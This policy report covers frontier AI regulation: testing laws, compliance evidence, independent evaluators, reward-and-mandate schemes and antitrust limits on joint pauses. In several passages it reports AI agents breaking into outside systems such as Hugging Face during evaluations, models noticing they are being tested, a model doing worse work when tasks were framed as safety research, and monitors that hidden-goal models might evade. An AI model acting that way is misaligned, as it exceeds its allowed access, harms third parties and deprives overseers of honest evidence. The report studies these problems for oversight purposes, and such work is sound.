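Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. They plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI and may clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill the present Congress doesn't pass will have to be reintroduced, and President Trump could veto new legislation.

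Neither the Senate negotiators nor the Democrats have publicly settled who would pay for outside tests. If each developer pays its own tester, the tester has a reason to please that developer. New York's method of charging all large developers to fund a state office could also pay for tests, and the developers would have no say in who ran them.

### Early evidence on compliance

These laws are too new to evaluate properly. Only California's and the EU's were in force during 2026. California's first report on safety incidents is due in January 2027, New York's first report in January 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029.

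Voluntary disclosure had been unreliable. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish one. Under SB 53, both reports would have been due by the day of release. Deadlines are easy to check, so the law will probably do more to make reports punctual than to improve the testing behind them.

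A dispute in February 2026 shows how hard the rest is to enforce when the developer writes the rule. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't shown it had them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No fine seems to have followed.

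In a more serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. It is unclear whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law counts a loss of control as reportable only if someone is killed or injured, though the break-in could qualify under the separate rule on deception.

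European officials have moved slowly and have not yet issued fines. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In October it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the office was still assessing the companies' replies as of December 6, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

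Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the hacks by AI agents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The act exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. The exemption is meant to protect experiments from bureaucracy, and safety researchers benefit from it. But the hacks happened during tests, so a broad reading of the exemption would leave some of the most dangerous work outside the law.

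### Too much burden or too little?

No developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with these laws. Suppose a developer needs ten extra staff to comply, at a total cost of $5 million a year. That would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but less than 0.01 percent for one with $60 billion. Money is unlikely to be the main burden on the largest developers, but writing the reports may occupy scarce staff who would otherwise do safety research.

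Companies also complain about conflicting state rules, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". This complaint is weak for the three laws in this section, because they share most of their definitions and long passages of text. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, describes its practices in detail and hires an auditor would satisfy the main requirements of all three. It could still face three separate investigations of the same mistake, and future laws might conflict more seriously.

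That risk is an argument for one national standard. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group that proposed the tax credit for AI safety, objects that the House draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. His objection is strongest if the national standard is no better than the state laws it replaces, because states could not add a testing requirement even after an accident showed it was needed. The three-year limit reduces this danger, but developers could release several generations of models in that time.

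Safety advocates have the better argument about what the state laws contain. The laws don't make any test compulsory or automatically stop a release after a bad result, and their fines are trivial for the largest developers. The penalty clauses in California and New York also apply only to companies with revenue over $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but those clauses set no fine if it doesn't. This spares startups a heavy burden, but the developer with the weakest safeguards could be one that faces no fine.

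## How can a government tell whether the research was done properly?

Rewards and mandates both depend on work that officials can observe. Officials can see that a developer ran a biology trial, published a report or spent $40 million on safety staff, but judging whether the research was good is much harder. A drug regulator can at least compare a trial with decades of similar ones. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could prove or disprove.

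A developer can collect a reward or satisfy a mandate with poor research. It can relabel capabilities work as safety work, choose an easy test, withhold a bad result, or do the minimum the rules allow.

### Relabeling capability work

If a government paid developers for better scores on safety benchmarks, a developer might raise its scores by training a larger model and collect the money without doing any safety research. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, investigated how often this would work.

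"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capability score for each model. This score captured about three-quarters of the variation between models. The paper then checked whether the models that ranked highest on capability also ranked highest on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

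About half the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and about the same for a test of everyday moral judgment. The Brier score measures calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it also improves when the model gets more answers right. Its correlation with capability was about 0.95, compared with about 0.2 for a measure of calibration alone.

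An improvement can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. If larger models repeat fewer medical myths, patients benefit. But developers would have built the larger models anyway, so rewarding the improvement wouldn't produce any extra safety. A government could instead pay only for progress beyond what capability predicts. If a new model scores 73, its predecessor scored 53, and other models as capable as the new one average 70, the developer would get credit for 3 points instead of 20.

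The models in that study and many of the tests are now obsolete. Several of the same researchers showed in 2025 that better tests are possible. In their MASK benchmark, they ask a model a neutral question, then give it a reason to lie, such as a job promoting a company, and count how often it contradicts its first answer. Larger models were more accurate but weren't more honest.

Training can also teach a model to do well on a particular test. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' scores on alignment benchmarks reflect this kind of training. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which this awareness affected their behavior. Adjusting scores for capability would make the problem worse, because a model that had learned the test would seem to have made a lot of progress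 that its capability didn't explain.

### Choosing an easy test

Anthropic argued in February 2026, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, its answer choices were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Opinions are much easier to collect than measurements, but they can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had slowed them down by 19 percent.

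METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model wasn't capable enough. So a developer can reach the right conclusion with inadequate research, and officials who checked only whether the conclusion was right would reward the developer anyway.

The timing of a test can also make it easier to pass. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. They would still satisfy a law that simply required a test before release.

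### Withholding a bad result

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what companies had published in journals. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a form that made them look positive. Turner and colleagues could discover this because the FDA had its own record of every trial. No regulator has a similar record of AI evaluations. Bad results that do come out may also come out late, as with the slow label changes for children's drugs.

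A developer can also publish its best estimate and withhold the uncertainty. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below double and added that the true figure could plausibly be more than double (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

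The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so this was less serious than hiding a failed trial. But readers couldn't tell how close the company was to a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

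### Doing the minimum

California enforces the safety framework that a developer publishes, so developers have a reason to promise little. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" as well as its broader safety policy. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, has criticized the compliance framework for being weaker than the policy and having no binding provisions on models that only Anthropic's staff use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this criticism and Dario Amodei's reply that the company needs the flexibility. Amodei has a point, because a company can do more than its framework promises, but a regulator can't enforce anything beyond those promises.

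If developers use AI to do the research a government is paying for, the AI may also do the minimum. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on research tasks when the instructions framed them as safety research.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions. One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on the company's ability to notice misalignment.

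In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. So their agreement offers little reassurance about more capable models.

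METR saw some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In both February and August, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. A government that paid whenever an outside evaluator endorsed the developer's conclusion would have paid both times. A government should ask evaluators to grade the evidence separately from the conclusion.

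### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

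A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the shortest of the three arrangements below:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
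| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope |
| Subject | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or their successors' | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

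Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to give them access.

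A right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a commercial reason but can also be a safety reason in a race. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the missing material. Apollo Research has a similar right to describe the limits of its work at OpenAI. The public therefore learns how much is missing but has to trust the evaluator about what the missing material shows.

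*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties couldn't legally audit a client, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR's criticism of the risk report suggests that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but the objection about authority is stronger. An evaluator that a company can dismiss has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and only a law could give the evaluator access that the company can't withdraw.

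### Who should pay the evaluator?

Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's share alone, at $200 million a year, would pay for about 100 trials like Active Site's.

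The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half the factories, paid them from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. Judgments about a model's hidden goals are also harder to repeat than pollution readings, so the Gujarat system would probably transfer best to known tests of AI models.

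### Five possible checks

| Check | Main cost | Failures it addresses | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying the study in advance | Experts' time | Relabeling, easy tests | A regulator with outside advisers |
| Paying for completion whatever the result | Nothing beyond the reward | Withholding bad results | The agency that pays |
| Compulsory publication | Little money, but possible help to attackers and rivals | Withholding bad results, relabeling | Developers, under a law |
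| Replication by a second team | Up to the price of the original study | Easy tests, careless work | Universities, nonprofits, contractors or rival developers |
| Government evaluators | Permanent staff and secure computers | Withholding bad results, doing the minimum | A public institute |

A specification has to be precise to be useful. In the Active Site trial, 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled that to 13.2 percent, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly four times as many as took part. If officials asked only for "a randomized trial", a developer could run one so small that it would almost certainly find nothing. Officials should state the smallest effect that the trial must be able to detect, which version of the model to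 use, whether to turn off its safeguards, and what counts as success. The FDA does something similar in its written requests for children's drug studies.

For open-ended research, officials can't specify the method, but experts could approve the developer's plan before the work begins. Some scientific journals already agree to publish a study based on its plan, before the results are known. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44 percent of such studies in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 percent of ordinary ones. Researchers may choose this route for more doubtful ideas, but the size of the gap suggests that guaranteeing publication gets many disappointing results published.

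Paying for completion whatever the result works in much the same way, but the payment may be too small to matter. In the earlier example, a $700,000 reward was enough to get the biology trial done, and a month's delay cost the developer $250 million in profit. If there is a one-in-20 chance that a bad result would delay the release by a month, the developer's expected loss from running the trial is $12.5 million, far more than the reward.

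Compulsory publication makes that inconvenience worse, so a government that requires publication must also require testing. Compulsory publication works best if developers must also register each study before they begin, because outsiders can then notice when results are not published. Developers could publish the plan and a summary of the results, and share any details that would help someone build a weapon only with the regulator.

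A second team can catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found a fourth while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. Preparing for an outside review had exposed a gap in the company's first search.

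A rival company can also serve as the second team. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, VentureBeat reported, and Anthropic said that no single team could explore every useful test. But companies that regularly test each other might learn to be lenient. Anthropic's risk report also includes a review by Claude, which can't replace an independent team when the question is whether Claude is trustworthy.

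A government doesn't have to repeat every study. Having a second team repeat one biology trial in five at full price would add an average of $380,000 to the cost of each trial. To deter a developer that could save $1.5 million by running its trial badly, the penalty would have to exceed $7.5 million each time a repeat exposed poor work. Developers should be penalized for breaking the agreed plan rather than because a repeat got a different result, since two honest trials of this size can easily disagree.

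Government evaluators could examine evidence that a developer won't show the public or its rivals, and a law could give them access that the developer can't withdraw. The British government's AI Security Institute has received about £66 million a year, enough for more than 40 trials like Active Site's. Such an institute could also investigate dangers that no specification covers, which makes it the best check on developers that do the minimum. But it has to compete with those developers for staff, and its own tests can go wrong. Anthropic says the British institute reported an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5, so public evaluators need secure facilities as much as developers do.

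## How could a reward and a requirement be combined for frontier AI?

Drug and chemical regulators built their schemes on conditions that frontier AI only partly shares:

| Condition | Medicines | Chemicals and pesticides | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | Yes | Yes | No, developers update models and replace them within months |
| Experts agree how to study it | Yes, through clinical trials | Mostly, through standard toxicity tests | Only for some dangers |
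| The regulator can refuse sale | Yes | Yes for pesticides, and in the EU for unregistered chemicals | In the EU, but no American law clearly allows it |
| Sales last long enough to reward | Often ten years or more | Often decades | Rarely more than a year or two |
| The danger begins with sale | Mostly | Mostly | No, developers use models internally first |
| Regulators know the producers | Yes | Mostly | Yes, there are only a few |

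Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA, examined several of these conditions in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under what he calls approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to run experiments on a new product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. This works best when the product stays the same. Pharmacies sell the same pill that patients took in the trial, but other companies can cheaply adapt an AI model, and it is unclear which adaptations should count as new products.

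Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. For instance, they always check a new drug for liver damage. Carpenter points out that medicine took a century or more to reach this stage, and that AI regulators will have to imagine failures that have never happened. This is a reason to require known tests and also pay for open-ended research.

Carpenter observes that drug companies try to stay on good terms with the FDA because their newest products earn the most and the next one will need approval. A frontier developer depends even more on its next model, so the power to delay that model would give a regulator strong influence over the developer.

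### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose avoiding the problem of the changing product by applying the law to large developers, whatever models they are training. They would identify these developers by, for example, annual spending on AI research, and they estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies.

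The main evidence offered for regulating the company rather than each model is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it spent longer working on each question, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10²⁶ calculations that American laws use as a threshold. A rule that applied to the company would have covered it. Such a rule can also cover dangers that arise before there is a product to regulate, such as a model that sabotages its developer's security systems during training.

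The proposal specifies who must do safety research but not what research. It also exempts a small company that cheaply modifies someone else's powerful model. Still, it suits open questions well, because a developer will probably still exist when a two-year study ends, even if every model in the study is obsolete.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency regulates five developers with combined revenue of $120 billion. The largest has revenue of $60 billion and the smallest $2 billion. All the figures are invented.

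1. The agency publishes a written question, such as how often a model with a hidden goal can get past the monitoring that developers use on their own systems, and what would make the monitoring better. It says what an acceptable answer must include, sets a deadline 12 months away and estimates the cost at $40 million.
2. Developers have 60 days to volunteer. Each volunteer submits a plan and a budget, and the agency chooses the best one with help from outside experts.
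3. The developer does the research and publishes the results, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Its rivals may use the methods for free. If the developer has followed the plan and met the deadline, the agency pays it 1.5 times the audited cost, or $60 million, whatever it found.
4. If nobody volunteers, the agency picks a team itself and bills all five developers in proportion to their revenue. The largest pays $20 million and the smallest about $670,000.

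The question resembles the FDA's written request for children's studies. In this design, the duty begins only if the reward fails. The EU's rule for children's medicines also combines a duty with a reward, but it requires a plan from nearly every company and rewards those that complete it.

The agency could pay in two stages. De Rojas and colleagues suggest this for children's cancer drugs, with one reward for early data that show whether a drug deserves a full trial and another for the final results. In the AI example, the developer might get $20 million at six months for work that cost $13 million. If the early results showed the approach was hopeless, the agency could stop there and save the other $40 million.

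If the agency pays 1.5 times the audited cost, a developer can raise its profit from $20 million to $30 million by spending $60 million instead of $40 million. For this reason, American law bans federal contracts that pay cost plus a percentage of cost. The agency should therefore fix the profit at $20 million when it approves the budget, and make the developer pay for any overrun. Developers would still have a reason to propose inflated budgets, so it helps to have more than one volunteer.

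### How large is the windfall?

Suppose the answer is worth $5 million to the developer that finds it, so the cost gap is $35 million. The table compares the scheme to a reward equal to 1 percent of a year's sales. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Largest developer | Smallest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost gap | 35 | 35 |
| Reward of 1.5 times cost | 60 | 60 |
| Windfall | 25 | 25 |
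| Reward of 1 percent of sales | 600 | 20 |
| Windfall | 565 | None, because it declines |

The reward tied to sales overpays the largest developer by more than half a billion dollars and still fails to attract the smallest. Six months of exclusivity would be worse, because it would be worth more than $9 billion to the largest developer by the formula used earlier for children's drugs.

The true windfall may also be smaller than $25 million. If the project ties up scarce chips, as in the earlier tax credit example, the developer also gives up $20 million of profit that no auditor will find in its accounts, which leaves a windfall of $5 million. When chips are less scarce, a lower multiple would be enough.

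The threat of a charge also means a smaller reward is enough. If nobody volunteers, the largest developer must pay $20 million toward a study run by someone else. Volunteering costs it $40 million before the reward, so it saves money by volunteering if the reward is above $20 million, or half the audited cost. But this works only if the developer expects the agency to carry out the threat and doesn't expect a rival to volunteer first. The smallest developer would owe so little that it would need a reward of almost the full cost.

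### What if one developer refuses to pay?

If the largest developer refused to pay its share and faced no penalty, the other four would have to pay $40 million between them instead of $20 million. That would give them more reason to refuse too.

The penalty therefore has to be larger than the share. A $1 million fine like California's would be enough for the smallest developer, but the largest would save $19 million by paying the fine instead of its share. A fine of three times the unpaid share would work for both. Unlike careless research, an unpaid bill is easy to detect, so nearly every violation would be caught and the fine doesn't have to be enormous.

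Money may not be enough if the researchers need access to the developer's models. If four of five companies gave access, the agency could finish a study of monitoring methods, but the fifth company might have the weakest monitoring. If that company still refused, the agency would need the power to delay its next release. In the United States, Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, or the agency could lose in court, as the FDA did over its first rule on children's studies.

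### Tests, questions and delays

The scheme is designed for open questions, so offering a reward for a known test would waste money. If each of the five developers ran its own biology trial at $1.9 million and received 1.5 times the cost, the public would pay $14.25 million for something the agency could require. A better rule would make all the developers split the cost of one shared trial and take part in it before a major release, or soon afterward if the trial takes too long. The agency would replace the trial when a better method appeared.

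If research on an open question becomes compulsory, the agency should penalize the team only for failing to make a serious effort. The FDA now applies the same test when studies in children are late.

A reward based on audited cost makes no sense for a delay, because the main expense is lost profit, and the agency would have to rely on the developer's own estimate of that. At the earlier figure of $250 million a month, a reward of 1.5 times the cost would be $375 million per developer for a one-month delay. Requiring every developer to wait under the same rule would be much cheaper. The rule would set a fixed limit, such as 30 days, and let developers release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

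### Could developers do the research together?

The makers of the four children's cancer drugs discussed earlier paid a shared research network to run most of their trials. This makes sense when few children have a disease and every company needs the same hospitals. AI developers face a similar shortage of people who can run difficult safety studies.

Frontier AI developers already have a shared body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It funds outside safety research and has an agreement for exchanging information among members. In the worked example, it could volunteer to answer the agency's question on behalf of several developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes other things developers could share, including accident and near-miss reports and computing power for safety tests.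 Smaller developers would benefit most from shared computing power.

Joint work between competitors raises antitrust problems. American courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, which is called the rule of reason. A federal law guarantees this more lenient treatment for joint research under a contract, and lets companies that notify the government limit the damages they might owe. Shared safety tests would probably qualify. But the law doesn't protect agreements to restrict what the companies sell, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint pause.

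Felstead considers four ways for developers to pause when a model turns out to be dangerous:

| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to stop if anyone's model fails a test | High |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor and stops when it reports a failure at any of them | Substantial, though the developers could argue for the rule of reason |
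| Legal requirement | The law makes developers stop | None |

On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. Two days after Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in an essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs treat that request as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

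The plaintiffs also stress that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down. Much of that argument wouldn't apply to the worked example, because the agency would ask the question and the law would impose any delay, so developers wouldn't need to agree on a pause.

For joint research, official antitrust guidance might be enough, without a formal exemption. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), one of the groups that defeated the FDA's rule on children's studies, asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the new guidelines. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed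 a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one over the slowdown. A narrow exemption would give developers more certainty, and senators tried to add one to the annual defense bill in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Felstead suggests protecting joint pauses only if they respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

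Joint research could cause delay, as the government alleged in its 1969 lawsuit against American carmakers. If all five developers work on one study, none has to worry that a rival will find the answer first.

The agency could reduce this danger by paying for two separate teams, at least one of them outside the industry. If each had a 60 percent chance of answering by the deadline, and their chances were independent, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one succeeded. A single joint team would need an 84 percent chance to do as well. The second team would double the cost, so the agency should fund it only when the harm from a late answer would outweigh the extra cost.

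### Objections to paying developers

Taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should pay a company with $60 billion in revenue a profit for studying dangers it is helping to create. Manufacturers normally pay to make their own products safe. The scheme partly follows this principle, because developers pay for known tests themselves and earn a reward only for research their rivals can use.

The agency could also fund the reward with a levy on the five developers instead of with taxes. The largest would pay $30 million of the $60 million. It would owe that share no matter who did the research, so doing the work itself would still leave it $20 million better off. This answers most of the objection, although developers might pass some of the levy on to customers.

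A reward could also discourage research that developers would otherwise do without payment. A company about to begin a study might wait to see whether the agency would pay for it. If one in three rewarded studies would have happened anyway, each additional study would cost $90 million instead of $60 million. The agency could refuse to pay for work that began before it published the question, and ask developers in advance what they were planning. But developers could conceal their plans, and the agency would never know how much research it had displaced.

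Small penalties can have a similar effect. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centers introduced a modest fine for collecting children late, more parents came late. The parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of extra childcare. Guilt may affect large companies less than it affects parents, but a trivial fine could still make it easier for managers to treat a safety duty as optional.

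Critics also suspect that large developers want regulation to protect them from competition. When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. He later asked for antitrust relief as well, and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that he was not alone in this suspicion.

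The worked example would do little to shut out small rivals, because the smallest of the five developers pays less than 2 percent of the bill and startups below the spending threshold pay nothing. A subtler risk is that large developers could steer the agency toward questions they find easy or already know how to answer. Letting universities and safety groups propose questions would help, as would making the agency publish its reasons for choosing one. Neither measure would fully solve the problem, because developers employ many of the leading experts, and officials may hope to work for them one day.

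A shortage of staff would limit how many questions the agency could handle. Carpenter reports that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. No government could hire AI experts on that scale, but none would need to, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of banks. The 160 people recommended for the EU's AI Office would cost about $48 million a year at $300,000 each, which is less than the reward for one question. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, since developers can pay far more. The agency should probably start with one or two questions a year, because a few well-chosen questions would be more useful than a dozen that nobody had time to check.

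Finally, developers might move abroad. Carpenter expects AI laboratories to be drawn to countries whose rules cost less to follow, and thinks common international standards matter more for AI than for medicines because the harm from a model could spread across borders. A country with a large market can apply its rules to every company that sells there, wherever it trains its models. The research also costs too little to make moving worthwhile, since the largest developer's $20 million share is about 0.03 percent of its revenue.

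A required delay is more likely to drive developers away, since a month's delay costs the largest one $250 million, not counting what it loses by falling behind foreign rivals. Rules about sales also can't stop a foreign developer from putting a dangerous model online for anyone to download. The government could ban local companies from using the model, but criminals would ignore the ban.
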